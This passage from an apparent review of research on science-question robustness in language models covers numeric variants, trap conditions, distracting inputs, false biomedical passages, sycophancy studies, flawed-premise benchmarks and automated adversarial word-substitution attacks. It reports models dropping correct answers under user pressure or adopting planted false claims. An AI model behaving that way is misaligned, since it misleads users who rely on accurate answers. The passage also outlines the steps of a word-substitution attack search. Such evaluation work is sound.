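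The most direct evidence on newer models comes from Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. They collected 436 problems from atmospheric science textbooks and made five numeric variants of each of the 346 problems whose numbers they could change. The model answers each problem by writing a short Python program, whose output must be within 5% of the reference answer.

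Ran and colleagues tested 16 configurations of nine models, with scores ranging from 41.1% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 97.6% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning. A remembered answer to an original problem would be wrong for its numeric variant, but no configuration showed a significant gap between the originals and the variants after a correction for multiple comparisons. They note that this doesn't prove that familiarity with the original problems gives no advantage, but it does count against a large one.

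The computer does the arithmetic in this test, so the result might not hold for models that calculate in prose. Arithmetic doesn't seem to be a major weakness of the stronger models, though. For models that could write working programs, accuracy on the original problems differed by no more than about 3 points between answering with code and answering without it.

Some of this steadiness in reasoning models may come from the way they solve problems. In *Symbolic or Numerical?*, Dan, Cai and Wang (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 tended to derive a formula in symbols and insert the numbers at the end, while DeepSeek-V3 mostly inserted them at every step. A formula derived in symbols can be reused with different numbers. On 193 textbook physics problems, an automatic classifier attributed 6 of R1's errors and 17 of V3's to calculation. Dan, Cai and Wang didn't change the numbers in any problem,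 so the link to robustness is only plausible.

Models still make calculation errors in longer derivations. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek v4 Pro, on 43 theoretical physics problems, each based on a published result with a changed assumption. When the models could use algebra software and look things up, their calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, while their conceptual errors stayed about the same.

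### Conditions that rule out the usual method

Changing the numbers in a problem tests whether a model can reuse a method, while changing a condition can test whether the model keeps using the method when it no longer applies. Ran and colleagues made such "trap" tasks by altering one condition of a problem so that its standard solution fails. A similar trap in mechanics would be a pendulum with a very wide swing, because the usual formula for its period holds only for small swings.

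For each trap, the researchers calculated in advance the wrong value that the standard method would give. They counted failures only on traps whose original problem the model had solved. The failure rate ranged from 36% for the weakest of nine configurations to 3% for the strongest. Reasoning lowered the rate for every model tested with and without it.

Traps that pushed an approximation beyond its valid range were the hardest, with a combined success rate of 42%. On the clearest of these, seven of the nine configurations returned the exact wrong value the researchers had predicted. Random errors would almost never produce this match, so it is good evidence that the models applied the familiar method. The models may still have noticed the changed condition but known no better method.

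Models can also fail this way on unmodified problems. One textbook problem in the same study is about how smoke spreads on a "totally overcast night". DeepSeek-V4-pro treated the air as stable because it was night, but clouds slow the ground's cooling, so the air is neutral. Across all configurations, only 2 of 48 attempts at this problem succeeded.

*PHYRD* also contains 63 problems whose answers are published results under the original conditions. These are different problems from the modified ones, so comparing the two scores doesn't measure the effect of changing a condition. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 68% of the published problems and 74% of the modified ones without tools, while Qwen3.7-Max solved 52% and 19%, but the modified set may suit one model better than the other. A paired test like the one with the traps avoids this difficulty.

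Outside science, *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that eleven models often repeated the familiar solution to a logic puzzle after a small change to the puzzle had made that solution wrong.

### Replacing the correct option

Multiple-choice questions without numbers need another kind of edit. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. If 2.02 s is an option for the 20 m drop, a model can pick it because it looks familiar. Without that option, the model has to reject the other three.

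Sánchez Salido and colleagues tested 16 models, all now superseded, on 13,346 MMLU questions. Average accuracy fell by 36 points, from 66% to 30%, and the average relative loss was 57%. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Ignorance alone can't explain a score that low, so the model must have been avoiding the new correct option, "none of the others". The researchers suggest this is because that option is usually wrong in exams.

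The science results for o3-mini, the most accurate model on the original questions, are more informative. The table reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. The last column converts the difference into points of accuracy.

| MMLU subject | Original | Option replaced | Approximate accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| College physics | 0.99 | 0.96 | 2 points |
| High-school physics | 0.90 | 0.76 | 11 points |
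| Conceptual physics | 0.94 | 0.62 | 24 points |
| College chemistry | 0.65 | 0.48 | 13 points |
| High-school chemistry | 0.90 | 0.64 | 20 points |
| College biology | 0.96 | 0.74 | 17 points |
| High-school biology | 0.94 | 0.60 | 26 points |

The drops vary as much within physics as between the sciences, probably because many college physics questions ask for a calculation. If o3-mini works out 2.02 s and doesn't find it among the options, it can choose "none". Its small losses on the mathematics tests fit this explanation. In biology and conceptual physics, the correct option is often the best of four descriptions, and a model may choose the second best when the best is missing. That would be a failure to rule out a plausible wrong option, and the model needn't have memorized the original answer to make it.

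Multiple-choice options can also help a model that calculates badly. Ran and colleagues gave models 670 problems from *AtmosSci-Bench* (2025), first with the options and then without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with the options and 60.0% without them. Some models calculated a wrong value and then chose the nearest option. Part of the gap came from faulty answer keys, which affected 19 of the 67 question templates. Without those templates, and after a correction for guessing, the gap still ranged from 12 to 27 percentage points across the models.

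### How much memorisation explains

If memorisation causes the losses in the replaced-option test, they should be larger on questions that models have probably seen in training. Sánchez Salido and colleagues compared MMLU, which is public, with 950 unpublished university entrance questions. The average relative loss was 57% on the public set and 50% on the private one. The difference is in the expected direction, but the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty.

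Their second comparison points against memorisation, which predicts smaller losses on translated questions because models are less likely to have seen them. They report smaller losses, but their averages show slightly larger losses in translation for both sets, at 58.4% against 56.9% for MMLU and 50.2% against 49.8% for the private questions.

Another test deletes the question and leaves only the set-up. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reports that models still gave the expected answer to 20% to 40% of mathematics problems, and attributes this to memory. But some of these answers could be sensible guesses, since a reader told only that a stone falls from a 20 m bridge might well expect a question about the time or the final speed.

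Familiarity still affects newer models in reading tasks. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names and facts in documents with invented ones. All nine models became significantly less accurate on reasoning questions whose answers changed as a result. When the answers stayed the same, the effect ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 1.5. These questions test reading, whereas Ran and colleagues tested scientific calculation with numeric variants and found no significant loss.

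There is much less evidence for chemistry and biology than for physics. EngiBench includes 467 chemical and biological problems, but its main results combine them with its other problems. Only 32 of the atmospheric chemistry problems in Ran and colleagues' collection have numeric variants, too few to detect a small effect. They also wrote 131 problems in four other fields, including environmental chemistry and ecology. Five models ranked in the same order on these as before, but a ranking doesn't show whether new numbers cause errors.

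Such tests wouldn't be hard to build. In chemistry, a program could generate many versions of the ethanol question by varying the mass. In genetics, a cross between two carriers of a recessive trait gives 25% affected offspring on average, and replacing one carrier with an affected parent raises that to 50%. A model that still answers 25% has probably recalled the standard case.

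## Experiments that add false claims, distractions or pressure

A researcher can also add something to a question without changing its original wording. The table shows four kinds of addition to the ethanol question from the first section. The correct answer to that question is 88 g.

| Addition | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant material | "The ethanol came in a blue bottle." | Ignore it and answer 88 g |
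| False passage | A handbook extract that says one mole of ethanol yields one mole of carbon dioxide | Point out the error and answer 88 g |
| False premise | "Given that ethanol has three carbon atoms, how many grams ...?" | Correct the premise and answer 88 g |
| Pressure | After the model answers 88 g: "No, I'm sure it's 44 g." | Check the calculation and keep 88 g |

A model can do this calculation itself, so it has grounds to overrule a passage or a user, but often it has no such grounds. If an extract reports a value that a laboratory measured last month, the extract is the best evidence available, and a model that ignored it would be useless for looking things up. A user who replies "You forgot that half of it evaporated" has also given the model a reason to change its answer. A changed answer is a fault only if the added text gave the model no good reason to change it.

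### Distractions in text and pictures

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, tested models that accept pictures as well as text. Their benchmark, I-ScienceQA, has 8,100 altered versions of school questions from the existing ScienceQA set. An earlier version of the paper, *On the robustness of multimodal language model towards distractions* (2025), describes the four ways they added distractions.

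- Add image: a question without a picture gets an unrelated one from an image generator, such as a landscape or abstract art.
- Insert image: a question with a picture gets an unrelated photo beside it or, in 100 cases, an object painted into a blank area.
- Add hint: a question with no accompanying text gets a short text written by GPT-3.5.
- Insert hint: GPT-3.5 works a distraction into text that already accompanies the question.

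The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points for some of the models. A minus sign marks a gain, and the last row shows the average for all 15 models with complete results.

| Model | Add image | Insert image | Add hint | Insert hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (probably) | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| InternVL2, 26B | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| InternVL2, 2B | 4.6 | 3.3 | 9.1 | 2.2 |
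| LLaVA, 34B | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| LLaVA, 7B | 3.3 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| VL-Rethinker, 7B | −0.3 | −6.2 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| Average of 15 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 2.5 |

The identity of the model in the first row is uncertain because the paper calls it "GPT-4o mini" in the table and "GPT-o4 mini" in the text, though it groups the model with the reasoning models. Most of the other models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

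Liu and colleagues conclude that text generally does more harm than pictures. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the pictures were only irrelevant, while some of the texts were contradictory or misleading. Contradictory hints lowered the score of VL-Rethinker, a reasoning model, by 3.0 points and misleading ones by 2.9. Irrelevant hints lowered it by only 1.3, and non sequiturs did not lower it. Most of the harm seems to come from false or confusing text about the question.

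Those figures are hard to reconcile with the 5.8-point drop in the table. In the same analysis, VL-Rethinker went from right to wrong on 2.87% of the questions, so its accuracy can't have fallen by more than 2.87 points. Perhaps the two results cover different sets of questions. Its 6-point gain from an inserted photo is also odd, and two other 7B models gained about as much. An unrelated photo can't supply the answer, so something else may have helped, such as the size of the combined image.

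The researchers also told three models to ignore irrelevant information. When the questions included an added hint, this instruction raised Qwen2-VL 2B's score from 54.5% to 62.6% but made almost no difference to Qwen2-VL 7B or CogVLM2. The 2B model's improvement may have little to do with distraction. Adding a picture hadn't lowered its score (63.3% with and without the picture), yet the instruction raised the score with the picture to 73.8%, so the instruction must have helped with something else, perhaps the answer format. Running the same instruction on the clean questions would show how much of the benefit is general.

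Further training on questions with distracting pictures raised LLaVA 7B's accuracy from 51.5% to 64.6% on held-out questions with an added picture. Practice on school science questions could account for part of this gain, so the fair comparison is with a model trained on the same questions without the distracting pictures.

### False passages in biomedical questions

Many products search for relevant documents and put them into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *LLM Robustness Against Misinformation in Biomedical Question Answering* (Bondarenko and Viehweger, 2024) tested what happens when the supplied text is wrong. Four models answered 2,400 questions that biomedical experts had written about diseases, drugs and genetics, of which 1,350 were yes-or-no and the rest free-form. The models answered each question with no passage, with correct extracts from research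 abstracts, and with a false passage. The same four models produced the false passages by rewriting the correct extracts to support a wrong answer.

| Model | No passage | Correct passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 65.1% | 80.2% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.1% | 79.4% | 19.1% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 58.2% | 80.0% | 17.4% |
| Mixtral | 54.2% | 78.0% | 15.7% |

These 2024 models are obsolete, but the design is still instructive. On yes-or-no questions, all four were right about 95% of the time when given a correct passage, but only 4% to 6% of the time when given a false one written by Llama. They almost always gave the passage's answer, whether it was true or false.

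The prompt described the passage as information "which you can assume to be accurate" and instructed the model to use as much of it as possible. A model that follows a false passage under that instruction is doing what the user asked, so the experiment can't show how often it would have accepted the passage otherwise. A version of the prompt that warned of possible errors would distinguish models that accept the false claims from models that only follow the instruction.

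Accuracy depended more on which model wrote the false passage than on which model read it. Average accuracy was 4% with Llama's passages and 28% with Gemma's, while the four models that read them differed by less than 4 points. Gemma's rewrites may have left more of the true evidence in place. Bondarenko and Viehweger also report attack success rates, but these can't be reconciled with the accuracies under the usual definition of attack success.

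Newer models still adopt false claims, and the stated source makes a large difference. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 on MMLU-Pro. They kept the questions that each model answered correctly and added a claim supporting the wrong option that another model ranked as most plausible. They attributed the claim to the user, a neutral third party, an expert, a reference work, several agreeing sources or a lookup tool.

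All four models followed some of the false claims. They followed claims attributed to credible outside sources far more often than claims attributed to the user, and the user's claims somewhat more often than those of a neutral third party. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record, with the sentence "This source has been correct on *p*% of previous questions". Trusting reliable sources more is sensible, but it means that a false claim attributed to a credible source is still effective against recent models. It remains unclear how these models would handle the biomedical passages, because the researchers don't separate the sciences from the exam's other subjects, and a short claim is weaker evidence than a passage of invented findings.

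### Users who insist on a wrong answer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 19 models on GPQA Diamond and on ARC-Challenge, a set of easier school questions. In the single-question test, the prompt includes a wrong suggestion, such as "I am a geographer, and I believe the answer is B." In the dialogue test, the model answers first and the user then proposes a wrong option. The table shows GPQA Diamond results for models that have all since been superseded.

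| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with suggestion in prompt | Correct answers abandoned in dialogue | Wrong answers changed to the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 81.3% | 82.8% | 3% (5 of 161) | 51% (19 of 37) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 63.1% | 13% (20 of 157) | 59% (24 of 41) |
| o3-mini | 68.2% | 27.3% | 42% (57 of 135) | 60% (38 of 63) |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.4% | 38.9% | 59% (48 of 82) | 95% (110 of 116) |
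| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.9% | 52.5% | 67% (117 of 174) | 100% (24 of 24) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.9% | 20.7% | 99% (88 of 89) | 100% (109 of 109) |

Accuracy alone doesn't protect a model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score without pressure and still changed two thirds of its correct answers. The form of the pressure also matters. GPT-4.1's score fell only 2.5 points when the suggestion was in the prompt, but the model changed more than half of its correct answers when the user objected afterwards. The models changed correct answers less often on ARC-Challenge, where the rate was 0.3% for o3, 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.

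Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the models accept valid corrections. When a model started with a wrong answer, the user suggested only a different wrong answer, so a model that rejected everything the user said would get a perfect score for resistance.

This weakens the case for their remedy, Pressure-Tune. They trained small open models on 11,190 dialogues in which a user proposes a wrong answer and the model explains why it is wrong. A stronger model, given the correct answers, wrote the explanations. On ARC-Challenge, the share of correct answers that Qwen3-4B abandoned fell from 45% to 1%, and its clean accuracy stayed at 85%. But the user is wrong in every training dialogue, so the model may simply have learned to disagree. When its first answer was wrong, the share of suggestions it adopted also fell, from 90% to 23%. That would happen whether it had become better at spotting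 wrong suggestions or just less willing to change its answers. Nevertheless, they say in the abstract that the method preserves responsiveness to valid feedback.

Half of the cases that Shapira and colleagues used for this comparison were valid corrections, in which the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. Claude Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5, but also harder to correct. Opus adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% of those from a source described as trustworthy, while Sonnet adopted 78% and 98%. System prompts that warned against sycophancy lowered adoption from both sources, even though the prompts mentioned only the user.

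Small changes in the script can also alter the measured rate. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) audits SycEval, an earlier benchmark of mathematics and medical questions that distinguishes regressive changes (from right to wrong) from progressive ones (from wrong to right). SycEval reports more sycophancy when the objection comes before the model's answer than when it comes after. But at the two milder levels of pressure, the early objection includes a proposed answer ("I think the answer is X"), while the late one is only a statement that the model is wrong.

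When the late objection was changed to name the user's answer, three small open models adopted that answer more often, by 14 to 50 points depending on the test. With an answer named in both versions, the timing effect reversed in three of five tests. Moving the formatting instruction from the objection to the question raised the rate of giving way by 19 points for one model and lowered it by 8 for another, on the same 36 questions. Two studies can therefore report different rates for the same model if their scripts differ.

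One of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, accepted more than 95% of correct suggestions whenever a late objection named an answer. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the same model gave up 92% of its correct answers on ARC-Challenge. Its high acceptance rate therefore apparently reflects a tendency to accept almost anything rather than openness to correction.

### Questions with false premises

When a question rests on a false premise, the model should object, and some of these questions have no valid answer. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaultyScience, a benchmark of flawed science questions collected from about 100 students. The test set contains 1,000 questions, 125 from each of eight fields, that two annotators independently judged unsolvable or badly posed. The researchers asked each question in three ways: plainly,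 with a request to mention any problem that prevents an answer, and with a direct question about whether it has such a problem.

| Model | Plain question | With the request | Asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Mixtral | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

In one example, the prompt falsely says that quenching and tempering, two different ways of treating metal, are the same, and then asks about enthalpy in metallurgy. GPT-4 explained enthalpy without correcting the false statement, but it identified the error when asked to judge the question. Ahn and colleagues conclude that models usually have the knowledge to detect the flaw but don't use it when answering.

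The last column alone can't support that, because every question in the test is flawed. A model that called all questions flawed would score 100%, and the prompt makes that answer more likely. Measuring false alarms requires a set of sound questions. The plain questions are also scored strictly. A response succeeds only if it recognises the flaw and doesn't answer a corrected version, so a model that said "Ethanol has two carbon atoms, not three, so the answer is 88 g" would fail.

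At least one answer key is wrong as well. A question asks how many electrons an atom has if its first two levels are full, and offers 2, 4 and 6. The key says 8, but full first and second levels hold 2 + 8 = 10. (The question is still flawed, because 10 isn't among the options either.)

With the plain wording, GPT-4 objected to 18.4% of the flawed questions in physics, 24.0% in chemistry and 31.2% in biology. Physics and chemistry differ by only seven questions. The gap between physics and biology is probably too large to be noise, but the flaws may just have been subtler in some fields. All four models are old, and there seems to be no comparable result for current models in chemistry or biology.

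More recently, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested models on 30 pairs of engineering problems. In each pair, one problem is sound and the other has one changed value or premise that makes it impossible, such as a load that would already have collapsed the beam. Three recent models each rejected 23 to 28 of the 30 impossible problems. When the researchers replaced the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, three of four models rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the sound ones.

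A model may also accept a premise because it is useful. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives an arithmetic example in which a problem asks for a total in dollars but never states a price. When the prompt added "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model answered that the total couldn't be determined. When it added that Jones sells each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42. The paper treats this as a failure, which is debatable because "given that" normally introduces something the reader should assume. The fault is clearer in its reading tests, where models sometimes attributed the invented premise to the source passage. In a long scientific task, a false premise that supplies a convenient number could affect every later step.

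Ahn and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training Qwen2.5-72B on examples of its own answers and its own verdicts on flawed questions, so that it would first choose between judging and answering. Its score on the plain questions rose from 10.8% to 67.8%, while its accuracy on GPQA, the larger set from which the Diamond questions come, stayed at about 34%. A second version, trained on GPT's outputs, scored only 42.7%. It never replaced an answer with a verdict on GPQA, but it did so on about 13% of a set of sound questions about causes.

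### Deference, trust or uncertainty

A model that changes its answer from 88 g to 44 g after a user objects may be deferring to the user, may be treating the user as a source that is usually right, or may have been unsure from the start. A simple calculation shows when a change is reasonable.

Let *P* be the probability that the model's first answer is right, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other three options. Let *a* be the probability that the user is right, and assume that a mistaken user picks one of the three wrong options at random. After the user names a different answer, the model's own answer is still the more probable one if

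*P* × (1 − *a*)/3 > *a* × (1 − *P*)/3

which simplifies to *P* > *a*. The model should therefore switch only if the user is more likely to be right than it is.

DeepSeek-V3 answered 45% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly, so on an average question there it would do well to defer to anyone who is right more often than that. It abandoned 88 of its 89 correct answers, which could be reasonable if the user were an expert. On ARC-Challenge, it answered 96% of the questions correctly, so deferring as a policy would make sense only if the user were right more than 96% of the time. Nothing in the prompt suggested such a user, yet the model abandoned 53% of its correct answers, which uncertainty and reasonable trust can't easily explain.

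Uncertainty seems to play some part. The models in that study kept correct answers more often than wrong ones, as they would if they were usually less sure when wrong. Researchers need further experimental conditions to identify the cause in a particular case.

| Control condition | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Ask the unchanged question 20 times | A firm answer from one that was close to a coin toss |
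| Object without naming an answer | The effect of being challenged from the effect of the suggestion |
| Attribute the same claim to other sources, with different stated accuracies | Deference to the user from trust in evidence |
| Say that the user won't see the answer | A wish to please the user from a revised judgement |
| Suggest the right answer when the model is wrong | Good judgement from stubbornness |
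| Include a sound twin of each flawed question | Detection of a flaw from a habit of objecting |

Gupta and colleagues sampled every answer 20 times because greedy decoding can miss sycophancy. If a model gives way in 20% of samples, its most likely response is still to hold firm, so a test with greedy decoding would record no sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether it matters who sees the answer. They told the models either that the user would see it or that only an independent grader would, and in both cases that only factual correctness counted. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases, so the models probably weren't trying to please a particular reader. Training that rewards agreement could still have given them a general habit of agreeing, whoever the reader is.

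They also looked for a shared mechanism inside open models and found a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy. Setting these weights to zero made the models defer to users much less often and left their other abilities largely intact, but it also made them less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

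## Attacks found by automated search

A program can search for harmful edits automatically, whereas a person has to think up a false passage or an insistent user. The search over option orders described earlier was a small example, with at most 24 orders per question. Word substitution allows far more versions. If ten words in a question each have five possible substitutes, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, and the program has to select which ones to try.

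### How a word-substitution search works

Researchers often use two search attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger, which Moradi and Samwald (2021) describe in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*. Each starts from a question that the model answers correctly. On the ethanol question, such a search would go roughly as follows.

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's probability for the correct option falls. The words whose deletion causes the largest falls are the most influential.
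2. For the most influential word, say "burns", list the words with the most similar embeddings, such as "combusts" and "ignites".
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech or that make the new sentence too dissimilar from the old one.
4. Put each remaining candidate to the model. If one makes the answer wrong, stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that did the most damage and go on to the next word.

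TextFooler only replaces words, while TextBugger also inserts, deletes and swaps letters. Some models return only their final answer, without probabilities, so the search has less information to guide it.

A search estimates a worst case, which a fixed edit does not, but only within limits on which words it may change, how similar the result must be to the original and how many times it may query the model. A harmful version may exist even if the search doesn't find one.

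The weak point is the similarity check, which can accept a swap that changes the correct answer. "Ethanol" and "methanol" appear in much the same sentences, so their embeddings are close, and a program might accept replacing one with the other. But burning 46 g of methanol gives about 63 g of carbon dioxide, which isn't among the options. If the program still scores 88 g as correct, it will count any other answer as a successful attack.

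Automated search makes the problem of damaged questions worse because it selects edits that lead to answers marked wrong. Suppose 5% of the allowed edits damage a question so badly that even a perfect model is marked wrong. A test with one random edit per question would overstate the error rate by 5 points. A search that tries 50 independent edits per question would find a damaging one for 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, of the questions. Someone therefore has to check the successful edits, not just a random sample of all edits tried.

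### Seven models and a borrowed attack

For the SciTrust 2.0 framework, Herron and colleagues ran three attacks on Llama2-7B, a model from 2023, using questions from SciQ (school-level science), GPQA Diamond and ARC-Challenge. The attacks were TextFooler, TextBugger and a stress test, which in this line of work usually means adding a true but pointless phrase such as "and true is true". The team then gave the questions edited to fool Llama2-7B to seven other models, a method called a transfer attack.

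Three of the seven models were general-purpose ones from 2025, all since superseded, and the other four were specialised in science. The table gives their accuracy on the unedited questions. Where it shows two figures, the first is for questions alone and the second for questions preceded by two worked examples.

| Model | SciQ | GPQA Diamond | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 97.05% | 74.24% | 97.94% |
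| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98.30% | 41.41% | 97.14% |
| Llama4-Scout | 31.36%, 96.73% | 37.90%, 42.92% | 40.09%, 93.17% |
| SciGLM-6B | 86.86%, 89.37% | 13.26%, 31.04% | 87.04%, 89.10% |
| Galactica-120B | 85.41%, 79.72% | 28.94%, 26.81% | 62.13%, 61.69% |
| Darwin1.5-7B | 17.03%, 64.42% | 54.26%, 12.63% | 19.38%, 17.84% |
| FORGE | 14.89%, 26.15% | 10.61%, 22.33% | 12.91%, 25.64% |

TextFooler generally caused the largest drops in accuracy. Averaged over the attacks and question sets, o4-mini lost the least accuracy, followed by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and FORGE, while Llama4-Scout lost a lot. Of the four science models, Galactica was the most vulnerable, and Herron and colleagues name FORGE, which comes from their own laboratory, as the most robust.

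FORGE's small drop in accuracy is a floor effect, meaning its accuracy was already too low to fall much. Without examples, it scored well below the 25% expected from guessing on all three sets, probably because the scoring program couldn't read many of its answers. If half were unreadable and the rest were random picks, FORGE would score 12.5%, close to its actual score. With two examples, it scored between 22% and 26%, about chance. A model that picks options at random keeps the same expected accuracy however badly an attack damages the questions, so the small drop doesn't show whether FORGE can understand an edited question.

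A floor effect can't explain why o4-mini lost the least, since it had almost the most to lose on SciQ and the most on the other two sets. It also can't explain why Galactica did worse than SciGLM. The two started less than 2 points apart on SciQ without examples, and Galactica had 25 points less to lose on ARC-Challenge.

Llama4-Scout's robustness is harder to judge because two worked examples raised its SciQ score from 31.36% to 96.73%. They probably taught it the answer format, since it is unlikely to have learned that much science from two examples. The lower score was only 6 points above chance, which left little room for a drop. A drop from the higher score could be much larger, but it could also include cases in which the edits made the model answer in the wrong format again. Darwin's scores on GPQA Diamond suggest a problem in the scoring or in the table. The model has 7 billion parameters,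 yet it beat Claude Sonnet 3.7 by 13 points without examples and fell below chance with them.

Random variation also affects the results. Herron and colleagues ran each experiment four times on most models but only once on o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 because of the cost.

### Edited questions with free-text answers

Herron and colleagues also tested the models on open questions that GPT-4o had written from review articles in chemistry, biology, physics and computer science. Instead of using a search, they had GPT-4o edit every question in three ways, regardless of how the edits affected the models.

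- The character edits replaced vowels with look-alike symbols, doubled letters in 20% of the words, deleted a letter in 15% and swapped neighbouring letters in 10%.
- The word edits replaced 30% of the nouns, verbs and adjectives with synonyms, added common adjectives and adverbs, dropped minor words and replaced some words with others that sound the same.
- The sentence edits changed the text at the level of whole sentences.

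On the chemistry questions, the character edits lowered the answers' similarity to the reference answers the most, and the sentence edits lowered it the least. When GPT-4o graded the answers, the character edits still lowered the scores of o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the word edits lowered Llama4-Scout's scores more than the character edits did.

The similarity scores are poor evidence of correctness. On the unedited chemistry questions, o4-mini and Galactica both scored 0.14 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, but GPT-4o graded their answers 0.95 and 0.30 on average. Since ROUGE-L didn't separate the best model from the worst, a lower score after an edit may mean only that the model worded its answer differently.

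The word edits can also change a question's scientific meaning. For example, adding the common adjective "strong" before "acid" changes the expected pH. GPT-4o was instructed to preserve the meaning, but the method doesn't guarantee that it did.

### What a transfer attack leaves unknown

Nobody adapted the wording of the edited multiple-choice questions to the weaknesses of the seven models. A search aimed directly at o4-mini would probably find failures that these questions missed, because it would look for words that o4-mini handles badly. The small drop for o4-mini shows that it resisted an attack designed for Llama2-7B, but not how it would do against one designed for o4-mini.

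The transferred questions may also have been weak to begin with. The search starts from questions the model answers correctly, and Llama2-7B may have answered few of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly. If it scored near 25%, the program could have built attacks for only about 50 of the 198 questions. Herron and colleagues don't say what happened to the rest. If those questions stayed in the set unedited, they would reduce the average drop for every model.

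Being related to Llama2-7B might also make a model more vulnerable, since models with similar training could share weaknesses. Darwin1.5-7B and Llama4-Scout both come from the Llama family. But Galactica, the most vulnerable science model, does not, so this relationship explains at most part of the vulnerability.

The average drop in accuracy under a transfer attack is a cleaner measure of harm than the success rate of a direct search, because the edited questions weren't selected for the target model's own failures. Random variation between reruns therefore doesn't inflate the drop the way it inflates the success rate. However, the drop doesn't measure the worst case.

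Directly attacking one of today's leading models would be expensive. At 500 queries per question, GPQA Diamond alone would require 99,000 answers, each with its own reasoning. There seem to be no results from such attacks on science questions. The closest recent evidence is that fixed synonym edits lowered GPT-5-mini's MMLU score by 9.3 points. A search could find more failures than those fixed edits did.

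### Swapping one drug or disease for another

Some attacks need far fewer queries because they change only one phrase. In *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024) took questions from American and Indian medical exams and replaced a wrong answer option with another name of the same type (drug or disease). They left the question and the correct option unchanged, and drew the replacements from lists of over 2,300 drugs and 9,800 diseases.

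The program picks replacement names at random, giving each candidate a weight of *h*ⁿ, where *h* is the distance between its embedding and that of the correct answer. At *n* = 0, every name is equally likely. At *n* = −10, a name half as far from the correct answer as another is 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely, so the program mostly picks names close to the correct answer. A positive *n* makes distant names more likely.

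The table shows results for the disease questions from the American exam, with one replacement per question. The last three columns give attack success rates. All the models tested are now obsolete.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Random name | Close name | Distant name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xl | 33.5% | 11.0% | 16.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% | 8.8% |
| Palmyra-Med-20B | 44.1% | 16.9% | 21.5% | 18.7% |
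| MedAlpaca-7B | 49.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 9.2% |
| JSL-MedLM3-8B | 77.1% | 9.5% | 18.5% | 11.3% |

Close names did the most damage in every row. The small advantages of distant names over random ones are less convincing, because Xian and colleagues tried many values of *n* and report the one that worked best, and the highest of many noisy results will usually beat a single random run.

More attempts raise the success rate, but more slowly than the rate for a single attempt would suggest. On the American drug questions, a single random replacement fooled Palmyra-Med-20B 12.6% of the time. If every question were equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, eight attempts would succeed on 66% of the questions. The actual figure was 30.1%, so the model must have been much easier to fool on some questions than on others.

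An option whose name is close to the correct answer can also be defensible. In one of Xian and colleagues' examples, a question whose correct answer is "diabetes II" gets "diabetes" as a wrong option. Type 2 diabetes is a form of diabetes, so a model that picks the new option gives a less specific answer rather than a wrong one.

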